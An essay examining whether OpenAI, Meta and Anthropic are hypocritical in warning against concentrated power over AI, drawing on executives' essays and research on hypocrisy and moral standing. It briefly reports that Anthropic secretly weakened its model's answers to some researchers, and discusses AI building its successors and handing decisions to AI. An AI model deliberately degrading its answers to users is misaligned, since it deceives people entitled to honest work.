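OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic deny that they are doing what they warn against. Their leaders argue that a company can build frontier systems and grow very large while leaving everyone else with more power, but they disagree about how this would happen. Altman expects power to spread as people use AI, Zuckerberg expects individuals with powerful AI to keep one another in check, and Amodei relies on courts, elections and regulators. Hassabis, who wants an outside body to vet frontier models, is closest to Amodei.

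### OpenAI: spreading power through use

In a September 2025 interview with the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, Altman said that he used to worry more about AI concentrating power, but now expected a broad "up leveling" of people (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

OpenAI's case starts with what AI can help individuals do. In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki gave mostly modest examples, such as making sense of a medical bill, caring for an ageing parent or understanding a legal decision. People with money already pay professionals for such help, so the gap narrows if everyone else can get similar help from an AI system. Altman made the same argument about business to the podcaster David Senra in August, predicting "the greatest boom in people starting smaller businesses than we have ever seen", as Wheatley reported. He conceded that the boom was arriving more slowly than he had expected when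 OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023.

The next step in the argument is that AI has to be cheap and plentiful, because a very capable system that only a few can afford would add to the advantages they already have. Making it cheap and plentiful takes an enormous amount of compute. Altman used this to explain "a lot of the things that we do that look weird", including buying huge amounts of compute on relatively small revenue and pushing to build data centres all over the world. On this view the data centres serve decentralisation, because a company short of chips has to ration its models, and the customers who can pay most will get them. The Decoder pointed out that Altman's principles also justify OpenAI's business decisions. That is true, but it would be true of any company that made money by acting on its ideals.

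Altman also argues that OpenAI should release each new system, instead of perfecting it in private, so that society can get used to one level of capability before the next arrives. Otherwise, he reasons, only OpenAI's own staff would know what to prepare for. He credits this approach, called "iterative deployment", to OpenAI's worry in 2019 about publishing the weights of GPT-2, though he now thinks the worry was misplaced.

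All of this depends on the premise that using an AI system gives a person a real share of power, even though somebody else owns the system and sets the terms. To support it, Altman and Pachocki compare AI to electricity. When power lines reached rural American towns in the 1920s, people didn't need to own a power station to get light at night, pumps and refrigerators, and later other things nobody had planned.

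The comparison is a good one, but companies didn't spread electricity alone. American states set up commissions to regulate what utilities could charge, and much of the countryside got connected only after the federal government began lending to farmers' cooperatives in the 1930s. Altman and Pachocki seem to recognise this. In a footnote about cars, they write that driving became broadly beneficial because societies added traffic laws, licences and crash tests, and they list public oversight among the things that matter alongside access. So even on OpenAI's account, cheap products are not enough. But Altman and Pachocki are much more specific about the products than about the oversight.

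### Meta: individuals who check one another

In Meta's August essay, Zuckerberg argued that no single superintelligence could be good to everyone, because people want incompatible things and it would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. He therefore thinks it is a mistake to try to perfect one benevolent system, however careful its developer.

Zuckerberg's alternative is to give everyone a personal agent, an AI system that acts on its user's behalf and is aligned with that user's goals instead of the company's, within legal and safety limits. The agents would then compete with and check one another, as people and businesses already do. So it matters to him whether the leading laboratories build AI for individuals or for institutions, as he says most of Meta's rivals do.

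The argument assumes that powerful tools largely cancel out when many people have them. Zuckerberg's example of the superintelligent lawyer makes this look easy because the two sides in court take turns, follow rules of evidence and accept a judge's decision. Much of the balance between them comes from the judge. Outside a courtroom, somebody with a dangerous tool can strike first.

Amodei had argued against relying on such a balance seven months earlier, in his January essay. AI companies train their systems in similar ways, so the systems may all fail in the same way at the same time. Training is also so expensive that most of the world's AI agents may derive from a handful of models. And if a technology favours attackers, a few bad systems could do great harm even when good ones greatly outnumber them. Mowshowitz, who quoted this passage, added that people balance one another partly because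 each person has only one body and roughly similar abilities, whereas anyone with more hardware can run more copies of an AI.

Zuckerberg doesn't want everyone to have equal power. He expects police and armed forces to have more compute than criminals, and sometimes better models. He would also give the American government access to new models while laboratories were still training them, so it could fix weak points in critical systems before the public got access. This makes his position more realistic, but also less different from his rivals' than he suggests, because the state would get the best models first.

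Zuckerberg is least convincing about biology. He notes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely done so. He would control physical materials, speed up cures, and adjust if harmful examples appeared. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* objects that he never explains how he would handle a harm "we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic. Casey Newton, who wrote the piece, disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, but the objection is sound. Waiting for examples is reasonable with most cyberattacks, since the victims usually recover, but the first engineered pandemic could kill millions.

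Zuckerberg also acknowledges that an AI system that can improve itself might get 100 or more times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of electricity. It could then outweigh everyone else combined while running on a fraction of the world's chips. He thinks any laboratory that refuses to let its AI improve itself will fall behind. His solution is for Meta, other frontier laboratories and cloud providers to build enough compute between them to stay competitive in self-improvement and still devote the "significant majority" of it to what individual people want.

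Meta therefore has its own argument that giant data centres protect the public. But under this plan, the balance of power among billions of people depends on how a few companies allocate their compute. If those companies put most of it into self-improvement, their users could do little about it, because many of the users' agents would run on the same machines.

### Anthropic: influence from the frontier

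Anthropic's founders left OpenAI at the end of 2020. Dario Amodei gave his account of why in a 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published as *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. He and his colleagues had measured how much AI models improved with more data and computing power when training one cost $1,000 or $10,000, and had forecast that the trend would hold even when training cost billions. OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed with the forecast, but Amodei felt they weren't taking the consequences for safety and national security seriously enough, so his group left to do things its own way.

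The reasoning that Anthropic has built on this goes roughly as follows:

1. Powerful AI is coming whether or not Anthropic builds it.
2. It is therefore better for some of the leading developers to be ones that put safety first.
3. A developer at the frontier can study the dangers in the most capable models, set an example for its rivals and give lawmakers evidence.
4. Selling AI pays for that work and makes other people listen.
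5. Laws, courts and elections can then restrain every developer, including Anthropic.

The clearest statement of the first two steps is in Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues' *Claude's Constitution*, the document that Anthropic uses in training to shape its models' character. They admit that Anthropic is in "a peculiar position", since it believes AI may be one of the most dangerous technologies in history and is developing it anyway. "We don't think this is a contradiction," they write, calling it "a calculated bet" that makes sense "if powerful AI is coming regardless". The rest of the argument depends on that premise. Amodei seems to have little doubt about it, and in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) he calls humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable".

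His evidence for the third step is mixed. At the Council on Foreign Relations he said Anthropic had spent years trying to understand what happens inside AI models, when the work had no commercial value, and had published the results for others to use. That shows good faith, but not that researchers need to own a frontier model to do such work. He also said Anthropic had delayed the first version of Claude by about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT and a race began anyway. The episode supports Anthropic's claim that others will go ahead regardless, but it also suggests that one company's restraint may not achieve much.

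Amodei's best example is the responsible scaling policy, Anthropic's promise to adopt stricter safeguards as its models become more dangerous. He said the other companies introduced their own policies within a few months. He also said that nobody truly knows what a model can do until a million people are using it. If he is right, a laboratory that never releases its models will miss some of their dangers, but releasing a model is also risky because the laboratory doesn't yet fully know what the model can do.

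The last step in Anthropic's reasoning concerns the spread of power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei argued that AI will soon be so capable that it may not be safe to entrust it fully "to either governments or companies". He cited the East India Company and the American industrialists of the Gilded Age as warnings, because they grew powerful enough to capture the state or behave like one.

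Amodei wanted governments to require independent tests of any model trained with more than a certain amount of compute. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI, and automated research that could speed up the other three. A government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, but the law would have to guard against political favouritism. In January he had mainly argued for limited rules while the evidence came in, but he said the risks had since become undeniable.

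Amodei also proposed limits on the state. Autonomous weapons would be subject to oversight by courts and legislatures, and governments could not use them on their own people. Officials could no longer get around privacy law by buying personal data in bulk. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have the right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government was using against them. This closely resembles Zuckerberg's superintelligent lawyer, but Amodei would make access a legal right, while Zuckerberg expects companies to supply it.

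This part of the argument assumes that public institutions are strong, fast and independent enough to restrain AI companies. Amodei has doubts about their speed. He began the essay by comparing governments to Treebeard, the slow-talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, and wrote that AI could go from an amusing toy to a "country of geniuses" in the years it takes Congress to pass a law. The export controls that took Anthropic's leading models offline that same month showed that the American government can move quickly when it wants to, but they imposed a restriction on foreign nationals rather than the kind of testing Amodei had proposed.

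### The rivals accuse one another

The companies' leaders don't accept one another's defences. They make much the same accusations against each other that outside critics make against all of them.

In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that he did not understand why anyone who expects AI to eliminate most jobs, and much of humanity's relevance, would rush to build it. He named nobody, but Amodei is an obvious target and Altman may be another. Platformer recalled that in 2015, the year he helped launch OpenAI, Altman called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Zuckerberg can ask the question more comfortably because he has never said anything so alarming about his own product. But he describes a self-improving AI that could overpower everyone else, and he plans to put some of Meta's compute into self-improvement.

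Two weeks later, in the interview with Senra, Altman complained about people who would trade liberty for safety. He said they are so alarmed by the risks that they "feel a need to protect the world". Wheatley applied this complaint to Amodei, which implies that Anthropic's caution is itself a route to concentrated power. The criticism has some force, because Anthropic had secretly weakened its model's answers to some AI researchers only two months earlier. But Altman's own principles allow for periods when OpenAI would trade some of its users' empowerment for resilience. He and Amodei both accept that such a trade is sometimes justified, though they seem to disagree about when, and perhaps about who should make it.

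The argument became more heated in November, when it turned to whether people should hand decisions over to AI itself. Altman told the DealBook Summit that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Three days later Madison Mills (2026) reported in Axios that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. She also quoted Amodei as saying in February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over".

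This matters for the spread of power because somebody has to train such a system and shape its values. If people let Claude make important decisions for them, Anthropic could gain influence over those decisions without seeking it. OpenAI could gain the same influence if people relied on ChatGPT, as could Meta if billions of people had its personal agents.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will' to*). But he distinguished this from letting AI carry out a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. He also accused some rival AI chief executives of reciting slogans about human agency, or about AI being only a tool, without "actually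 doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He called this "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, agreed with him about the slogans.

Amodei has a point, because OpenAI is trying to build an automated AI researcher, which is hard to describe as just a tool. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, also thought that the executives might be closer in practice than in their rhetoric. Altman had told the United Nations Security Council in September that autonomous systems could "make decisions that people no longer understand or control", and Amodei says much the same.

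But the accusation also fits Anthropic. In his post, Amodei said there might need to be limits on AI that builds its own successors, and that he did not expect it to be safe for Claude to do this entirely by itself. He didn't say where the limit should be. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026), an AFP report carried by The Straits Times, contrasted this with what Anthropic had told investors before its stock market listing that month. In its filing, the company wrote that every Claude model speeds up work on its successor, and that Claude had written over 90% of the contributions to its code in September. People may still be supervising all of that work, but Claude's role in building its successors makes it a strange example to contrast with rivals who have only changed their slogans.

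The executives know the technology well and are quick to see flaws in each other's arguments. But they also compete for the same customers, investors and staff, so their criticisms of each other deserve as much suspicion as their defences of themselves.

### Does admitting the tension help?

Each company has admitted part of what its critics allege. Altman acknowledged in his April principles that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world", and he and Pachocki wrote in June that the incentives created by commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". But they present OpenAI's size as the way to keep its promise to resist the concentration of power, and neither has said that the two conflict.

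Zuckerberg called Meta founder-controlled and said the chief executives of all frontier laboratories have extensive authority over which models to release. He also promised new powers to Meta's independent directors, but those powers would constrain him less than they appear to if he can replace the directors.

Amodei has conceded the most. He told his Indian interviewer in February that there is "a certain randomness" to how a few people end up leading companies like his, Fortune reported. In January he warned, in Axios' summary, that AI offers so much money and power that leaders will be tempted to play down the risks. Askell and colleagues write in Claude's constitution that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently. Few companies publish such statements about their main activity. Anthropic's excuse is that it has to act in the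 world as it is.

People who call someone a hypocrite usually accuse them of deceit, which means pretending to hold a principle or hiding conduct that violates it, and of inconsistency, which means acting against a principle they really do hold. A company that admits the tension largely answers the charge of deceit, at least on the matters it has been open about. Anyone who has read Amodei's essays knows that he thinks companies like Anthropic are dangerous. But the admission doesn't answer the charge of inconsistency, because the company keeps doing what it did before.

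Whether Anthropic is inconsistent depends on what its principle is. Imagine a driver who campaigns for a lower speed limit while keeping up with fast traffic. If he wants a limit that applies to everybody, he can match the speed of the cars around him without violating his principle, and he may be right that slowing down alone would cause an accident. Anthropic says more or less the same about itself. But this defence requires the driver to support a limit when somebody proposes one, even if it is stricter than he would like, and to keep up with the traffic rather than set the pace. Mills reported in November that many people see Anthropic as leading at the frontier, which makes the second condition hard to meet.

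OpenAI and Meta can't use the driver's excuse in the same way. As well as calling for rules that would bind everyone, they said they would put power in people's hands, and they can't keep that promise by being frank about how much power they still have. It would help if they made commitments that outsiders can check, such as setting a date for releasing a model or agreeing to leave a decision to someone else.

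Talking openly about the dangers it poses can also help a company's business. The company looks more trustworthy than one that doesn't, and may find it easier to keep employees who would otherwise resign. So a company can benefit from admitting these dangers without doing anything to make the public safer.

Still, it is better for the companies to admit these things than to hide them, because other people can use the admissions. Sacks turned Amodei's warnings into an argument against trusting Anthropic, and legislators can cite them in support of a bill. Amodei welcomes some of this. He wrote in June that when people become worried because AI leaders have been open about the risks, that is "democratic accountability working as it should". But accountability also requires that voters and lawmakers can make a company do something it would rather not do.

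## A third view: the charge can be fair and the warning still true

A company can be hypocritical and still be right that concentrated power over AI is dangerous. Yet the critics and the companies both argue as if the danger, along with much else, depended on whether the companies are hypocrites.

The objection has two premises:

1. The company condemns the concentration of power over AI.
2. The company's own conduct concentrates power over AI.

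People who accept both premises draw some very different conclusions from them:

- The company's warning is false.
- The company is insincere.
- The company has no standing to criticise others, meaning no moral entitlement to do so, whether or not its criticism is true.
- Nobody should trust the company to govern itself.

None of these follows from the premises alone, and the extra assumptions they need are not equally plausible.

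The premises are also open to question. Altman and Zuckerberg have condemned concentrated power in general, whereas Amodei and Hassabis object mainly to unchecked power. And building frontier systems doesn't always concentrate power. When OpenAI caught up with Google, the number of leading laboratories rose from one to two. But suppose both premises are true of some company.

### Is the warning false?

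Rejecting a claim because the person who makes it doesn't live by it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy* (Aikin, 2008) gives the example of a father who smokes and tells his son not to. The son can fairly complain, but his father's smoking doesn't make cigarettes any safer. Similarly, the danger of concentrated power over AI depends on what AI can do and how well courts, elections and competitors can restrain whoever controls it, not on whether Altman is consistent. According to an article in Scientific American, accusations of hypocrisy tend to cut short rational examination of what the accused said.

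Anyone who makes the objection already accepts half of the companies' warning, because the objection's second premise is that power over AI is becoming more concentrated. The other half is that this concentration is dangerous, and most of the critics believe that too. Konwinski, Scott and Sacks disagree about nearly everything else, but all three fear a future in which a few organisations control the most powerful AI. Even if they are right to call the companies hypocrites, they can't use that to dismiss a warning they agree with.

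Aikin thinks the textbooks dismiss *tu quoque* too quickly, because people often believe a claim partly on the speaker's authority. An authority is useful only if she says what she thinks. If her conduct shows that she doesn't believe her own advice, her listeners lose one reason for believing it, though they may have others, such as the medical research in the son's case.

A company's hypocrisy therefore matters more the more people have to take its word. Anyone can look up what frontier models cost to train, count the companies that can afford it, and read their terms of service. But outsiders know much less about unreleased models, or about how much of a laboratory's research is already done by AI. If Amodei seems insincere, people can reasonably give less weight to what he says about those things. That would leave them about where they were before he spoke, with no new reason to think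 that concentrated power is safe.

Aikin also describes people who treat hypocrisy as evidence that a proposal is unworkable. On this view, if even the companies that say they fear concentrated power keep accumulating it, perhaps restraint is unrealistic. He notes that the other side can sometimes turn such arguments around, a move he calls "tu quoque judo". Anthropic could try this by arguing that if even a worried developer can't realistically hold back alone, only rules that bind every developer will work. That is a decent argument for regulation, but it doesn't help a company that also resists regulation.

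### Is the company insincere?

People who infer insincerity from conduct assume that actions are better evidence of belief than words. Aikin thinks this is often true, but he adds conditions that rule out more innocent explanations.

One such explanation is weakness of will. Aikin imagines a vegetarian who eats a plate of ribs when she is taken to the world's best barbecue. She has failed to live by her principle, but she still believes in it, and one lapse doesn't make her a hypocrite. If she stopped at the barbecue every week, people would have reason to doubt her. This excuse barely helps AI companies, because they plan frontier systems years ahead and raise billions of dollars to build them, which looks much more like a weekly habit than a single lapse.

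People also change their minds. Aikin's example is an atheist who was once an altar boy. His childhood is no evidence that he secretly believes in God, because people are hypocrites only if they say one thing and do another at about the same time. This defence partly helps OpenAI, which planned in 2015 to publish its research widely and warned in its 2018 charter that it would publish less. A company may revise a policy openly, so long as it stops taking credit for the old one. But Altman restated OpenAI's commitment to decentralised power in April 2026, so he can't say the company has changed its mind about that principle.

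Holding others to a different rule can be fair when their circumstances differ. A father who sends his small child to bed at 7:30 and stays up until midnight isn't applying a double standard, because children need more sleep. An AI company might similarly argue that power is dangerous in careless hands but not in its own. But doctors can confirm that children need more sleep, while the company is largely vouching for itself. Sutskever and Brockman refused to make this exception for Musk in 2017.

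The last excuse is constraint. Alicke, Gordon and Rose point out in *Hypocrisy* that people sometimes act against one of their values because the situation brings another into play, as when an honest person tells a small lie to spare a friend's feelings. Anthropic makes this kind of excuse when it argues that leaving the frontier to less careful developers would be worse. If that is true, its conduct is compatible with sincere alarm. The excuse fails if rivals would slow down when Anthropic did, although Anthropic might still sincerely believe it.

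An insincere company and a sincere company under pressure can behave in similar ways. To tell them apart, outsiders need evidence of what the leaders say in private, or of what they do when keeping to the principle would hurt the company. The 2017 email about an "AGI dictatorship" is evidence of the first kind, but Altman received it rather than wrote it, and it is nine years old.

A company can also be hypocritical without being insincere. In *From Inconsistency to Hypocrisy*, Effron, O'Connor and colleagues (2018) reviewed research on how people react when somebody says one thing and does another. They propose that people who notice the mismatch look for an explanation, and condemn it as hypocrisy if they think the speaker is claiming an unearned moral benefit. Otherwise they may not mind, and may even be inspired, for instance by a leader who describes an ideal the organisation hasn't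 yet reached.

This helps separate hypocrisy from mere inconsistency by focusing on what a company gains from its principles. An AI company seen as principled may find it easier to recruit researchers and win over legislators. Brockman told Musk in 2018 that the moral high ground was OpenAI's "biggest tool". If OpenAI still benefits from that reputation without doing what earned it, the charge of hypocrisy is fair even if Altman believes what he writes.

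### What people hold against hypocrites

Psychologists have tested why people judge hypocrites more harshly than others who do the same thing. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) proposed that condemning bad behaviour signals that you don't do it yourself. When someone who condemns cheating turns out to cheat, people feel deceived.

The researchers ran five online studies. In the first, 619 participants read stories about a runner who took performance-enhancing drugs, a student who cheated in a chemistry exam, an employee who missed a deadline and a member of a hiking club who was unfaithful, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. The stories varied in who condemned the behaviour and whether participants learned how the character they were judging had behaved. Participants thought better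 of a character who condemned the behaviour, but only when they didn't know what that character did in practice. In the second study, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than denying having done it.

In the third study, 451 people rated characters who did something mildly wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Hypocrites, who had just condemned the act, averaged about 32. Liars, who had denied doing it, averaged 36, and characters who had said nothing averaged 45. The gap between hypocrites and liars is too small to conclude much from, but both were rated clearly lower than the characters who had said nothing.

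The fourth study is the most relevant to AI companies. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemned an act but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who did the same thing without condemning it. The fifth study showed that the admission has to be about the same act. Participants judged hypocrites no less harshly for confessing to something unrelated but equally serious.

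If people judge companies in the same way, Amodei's openness should protect him from the extra dislike that hypocrites attract, but not from criticism of what Anthropic does. People judged the honest hypocrites as harshly as ordinary wrongdoers, and anyone who thinks it is reckless to build frontier AI will still think so after Amodei admits the danger. His openness also covers only what he disclosed, and nobody could have learned from his admissions that Anthropic would secretly weaken Fable 5's answers to some researchers.

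People who are open about not practising what they preach still get called hypocrites. Alicke and colleagues asked 959 psychology students whether characters in various stories were hypocritical. One was a teacher who had smoked for years and urged his students not to. When he was open about his smoking, 39% called him a hypocrite, compared with 71% when he kept quiet about it and 90% when he lied. Other openly inconsistent characters were called hypocritical more often. For example, 73% of students thought it hypocritical for an unmarried woman to say that premarital sex is wrong while being open about having sex herself.

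These results conflict less than they seem to with those of Jordan and colleagues, because Alicke's team asked whether a person was a hypocrite, whereas Jordan's asked how good, likeable or trustworthy the person seemed. So some readers of Amodei's essays may call him a hypocrite and think no worse of him for it. The students also made allowances for pressure. Only 12% condemned an anti-drug campaigner who gave in once and took a painkiller for a severe back injury, but 92% condemned her when she took painkillers repeatedly because she liked how they made her feel.

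Candour has risks too. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Huppert and her co-authors describe research suggesting that people who admit to a nuanced moral position can fare even worse than hypocrites. This may help explain why companies state their principles so broadly. A chief executive who said concentrated power is sometimes acceptable in the right hands might be giving his real view, but he would probably get a worse reception than one who condemned it outright.

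### How hypocrisy affects support for a policy

In 2016, Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber published two large online surveys testing whether a speaker's conduct changes what people think of his advice. Each participant read one of 18 descriptions of a climate researcher who advised people to use less energy. A large personal carbon footprint badly damaged the researcher's credibility. On a scale from −1 to +1, his credibility averaged +0.55 when his footprint from home energy use was small and 0.00 when it was large. His credibility was strongly related to whether people intended to follow his advice. Nearly 90% of those who found him most credible intended to save energy at home, compared with fewer than 30% of those who found him least credible.

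The 2016 surveys were about personal habits, but AI companies mostly give advice about public policy. Attari, Krantz and Weber examined policy advice next, in *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support* (2019). They asked 3,646 Americans to read about a talk in which a leading climate researcher recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax or more nuclear power. When an audience member asked about the researcher's own energy use, he said either that he had a modest home with a low energy bill or that he had a large one with a high bill.

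The researcher's credibility averaged +0.51 when his home was modest and +0.07 when it was large, a drop of about 22% of the scale's length. Support for his policy fell much less. For five of the six policies, it fell by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, or about 5% of the scale's length, and for renewable energy the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. So people mostly held the large house against the researcher rather than his proposal. Still, the size of his house has no bearing on whether a carbon tax would work, and those who turned against the tax because of it were committing a mild form of *tu quoque*, unless they had been relying on him as an expert.

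Speakers can regain credibility by changing their behaviour. In another survey, Attari and colleagues told 1,772 people about researchers who used to fly a lot or waste energy at home but had since cut back. Participants found these researchers about as credible as those with small footprints, even when they had only partly reformed. They seem to have judged the researchers on their current behaviour, which is encouraging for a company willing to change its own.

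All of these experiments measured what people said about imaginary characters, usually within minutes of reading about them. The participants in the 2019 paper were also younger and more liberal than Americans overall. People also apply the penalty unevenly. *Climate hypocrisy attacks are bipartisan, but their psychological impact is unequal* reports two studies, with 962 participants in total, in which hypocrites got more blame than people who had said nothing, but the difference was smaller when the hypocrites were on the participant's own political side. Jordan and Sommers (2022), in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, also concluded that hypocrites aren't always penalised. An admirer of Meta may therefore notice Anthropic's inconsistencies sooner than Zuckerberg's, and an admirer of Anthropic may do the opposite.

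Attari herself does not recommend ignoring hypocrites. In *No One's Perfect*, published in Behavioral Scientist, she wrote that she would take a smoker's advice to quit if the argument was sound, because she doesn't know what constraints the smoker is under.

### From individuals to companies

Some of this applies to companies too. Effron and colleagues found that people often react to organisations much as they do to individuals, perhaps because they think of an organisation as having a mind. They cite research on firms caught backdating stock options, which made executives' pay look less generous than it was. Share prices fell further at firms that had earlier advertised their good corporate governance than at firms whose good works were in other areas. In another study they cite, shareholders rewarded companies that said they would reform their governance, whether or not the companies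 did. A company can benefit from claiming to behave well as long as nobody checks, much as the characters in Jordan's first study did.

Sincerity is harder to attribute to a company than to an individual, because a company's chief executive, directors, investors and thousands of staff believe different things. In July 2026, for example, some employees and their employers signed different open letters. The question of whether OpenAI "really believes" in decentralised power may therefore have no answer. It is more useful to ask whether the company's rules, budgets and incentives would make it act on that belief even if its leaders changed.

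Weakness of will is also a poorer excuse for a large company's repeated lapses than for a tired person's. Companies do give in to temptation, but a large one usually has lawyers, committees and months to reconsider.

AI companies also contribute far more to the problem they warn about than the climate researcher does. His heating has almost no effect on the climate, so his energy use matters mainly as evidence of his character. But OpenAI's size is a substantial part of the concentration that Altman warns about, and OpenAI's conduct would have the same effect on the distribution of power even if everyone agreed that he was sincere.

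### Does a hypocrite have standing to criticise?

Philosophers have mostly discussed standing in connection with blame. G. A. Cohen's *Casting the First Stone* (2006) started much of the discussion. After hearing an Israeli official condemn Palestinian terrorism, Cohen asked whether the official was in a position to do so. He argued, without defending terrorism, that an act can be wrong even if a particular person is the wrong one to say so. He distinguished two reasons for telling a critic to keep quiet: the critic has done something similar, or shares responsibility for the act he is condemning.

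Both complaints come up in the argument about AI. Calling Altman a hypocrite is the complaint about similar conduct. Blaming Anthropic's founders for helping to start the race while they were at OpenAI is the complaint about shared responsibility, which would still apply even if Anthropic's conduct were now perfectly consistent.

R. Jay Wallace argued in 2010 that hypocritical blame is wrong because it violates the principle that people are morally equal. Everyone has an interest in avoiding moral criticism. A hypocrite protects himself from it while exposing others to it for the same fault, and so treats his own interests as more important than theirs.

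Fritz and Miller make this idea precise in *Hypocrisy and the Standing to Blame*. In their example, two students, Jeff and Kate, both cheat on the law school entrance test. When Jeff reproaches Kate, she asks what right he has to blame her. Cheating alone doesn't make Jeff a hypocrite, because if he blamed himself just as much, Kate's retort would lose most of its force. Fritz and Miller therefore define a hypocrite as someone who is to blame for breaking a norm and who, without good reason, is disposed to blame others for breaking it but not himself.

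Their argument that such a person loses the right to blame goes as follows:

1. People have a right to blame one another because they are morally equal.
2. Someone who blames others but exempts himself, without good reason, rejects that equality, at least implicitly.
3. He therefore rejects the basis of his own right to blame.
4. Someone who rejects the basis of a right forfeits the right.

The loss is limited to the norm in question. Jeff could still blame Kate for stealing, if he doesn't steal. And Kate has still cheated, whether or not Jeff can blame her for it.

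Macalester Bell disagrees that hypocrites lose their standing to blame. She pointed out in 2013 that people can be mean, petty or arrogant when they blame others, and nobody concludes that they have no right to do so. She asks why hypocrisy should be the one fault that silences a critic. Fritz and Miller answer that arrogance doesn't undermine the basis of blame as hypocrisy does, and they return to her challenge in *The Unique Badness of Hypocritical Blame*.

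Their answer depends heavily on the argument's last step, which is doubtful. Someone who doesn't believe in free speech still has a right to it, so rejecting the basis of a right doesn't obviously forfeit it. Arguments about standing can also go on indefinitely. A reply to Cohen that borrows his title, *Casting the first stone*, applies his test to him, arguing that his condemnation of Israel was ungrounded and motivated by anger, so he had no standing to make it.

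Bell's view also seems better suited to public debate about AI. The leaders of AI companies know a lot about each other's conduct, and the public would learn less about it if only blameless leaders could speak. When Zuckerberg criticises laboratories that keep powerful models for themselves, people can use his criticism and also ask him to release Meta's best models.

Standing concerns blame, and much of what the companies publish doesn't blame anyone. In his January essay, for example, Amodei ranked possible dangers and proposed laws. A warning can be useful whoever gives it. If a man who has set fire to a house shouts that it is burning, the people inside should still get out. Standing becomes relevant when the companies accuse one another, as Altman did when he complained about people who would trade liberty for safety.

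Fritz and Miller's account suggests that, to keep its standing, a company would have to hold itself to the standard it applies to others or give a good reason for treating its own case differently. Amodei included AI companies in his list of dangers and didn't exempt his own. That is close to what they ask for, but it isn't quite self-blame, because Anthropic thinks its bet is justified. If Anthropic is right, it isn't to blame for the bet and so isn't a hypocrite about it on Fritz and Miller's definition, but if it is wrong, it has been excusing itself for something it would probably criticise in a rival.

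### Distrust doesn't depend on hypocrisy

The easiest conclusion to defend is that nobody should trust a company to govern itself, and it doesn't depend on either premise. Even a perfectly sincere and consistent company would profit from some answers to questions about its own safety and power, and outsiders still couldn't see much of what it does. Judges aren't allowed to hear cases in which they have a financial interest, even if they are honest. Amodei accepted something like this in his June essay.

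Evidence of hypocrisy can strengthen the case, because it gives some idea of how a company will use its discretion. But critics who rest the whole case on hypocrisy weaken it, because a company could escape the charge just by lowering its standards. Alicke and colleagues remark that people with lax standards may be bad but aren't hypocrites. An AI company that openly set out to dominate the world wouldn't be a hypocrite either, but it would deserve less trust than OpenAI does.

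### Motives and independent experts

Critics often add that the companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to sell it, or to persuade governments to shut out their competitors. The essayist Alexander (2026) replied in October, in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, that all such stories are "clearly false". He argued that experts with no ties to the companies are just as concerned, and that the companies' leaders expressed the same fears before they had companies to promote.

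Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics without a company affiliation. Over half thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. He also cites people who gave up money or a position to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun for their work on deep learning, left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology. LeCun, the only one of the three who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company, the opposite of what the critics' theory would predict.

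Alexander's best evidence about the leaders concerns Amodei, who discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in a 62-page debate recorded in October 2013. Amodei didn't work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that he feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could cooperate instead.

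This is strong evidence against the theory that the companies invented the danger as a marketing device. Alexander shows that many outsiders are worried, but a survey mostly of academics can't by itself show that they are as worried as people inside the companies. The outsiders are also more independent financially than intellectually. Amodei's 2013 debate was with Yudkowsky, among others, and some of today's experts and executives learned to worry about AI from the same few people.

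A sincere fear doesn't rule out self-interest. Someone who has believed since 2013 that AI is dangerous may also conclude in 2026 that the safest policy is the one that suits his company. He needn't be lying, since people easily persuade themselves of what is convenient. So Alexander's evidence counts against deliberate deceit, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's support for any particular law is unbiased. It is also a poor guide to how a company will behave as a whole. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, recalled presenting a plan to avoid an arms race by forming a coalition of laboratories. According to Hedley, Brockman kept returning to how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

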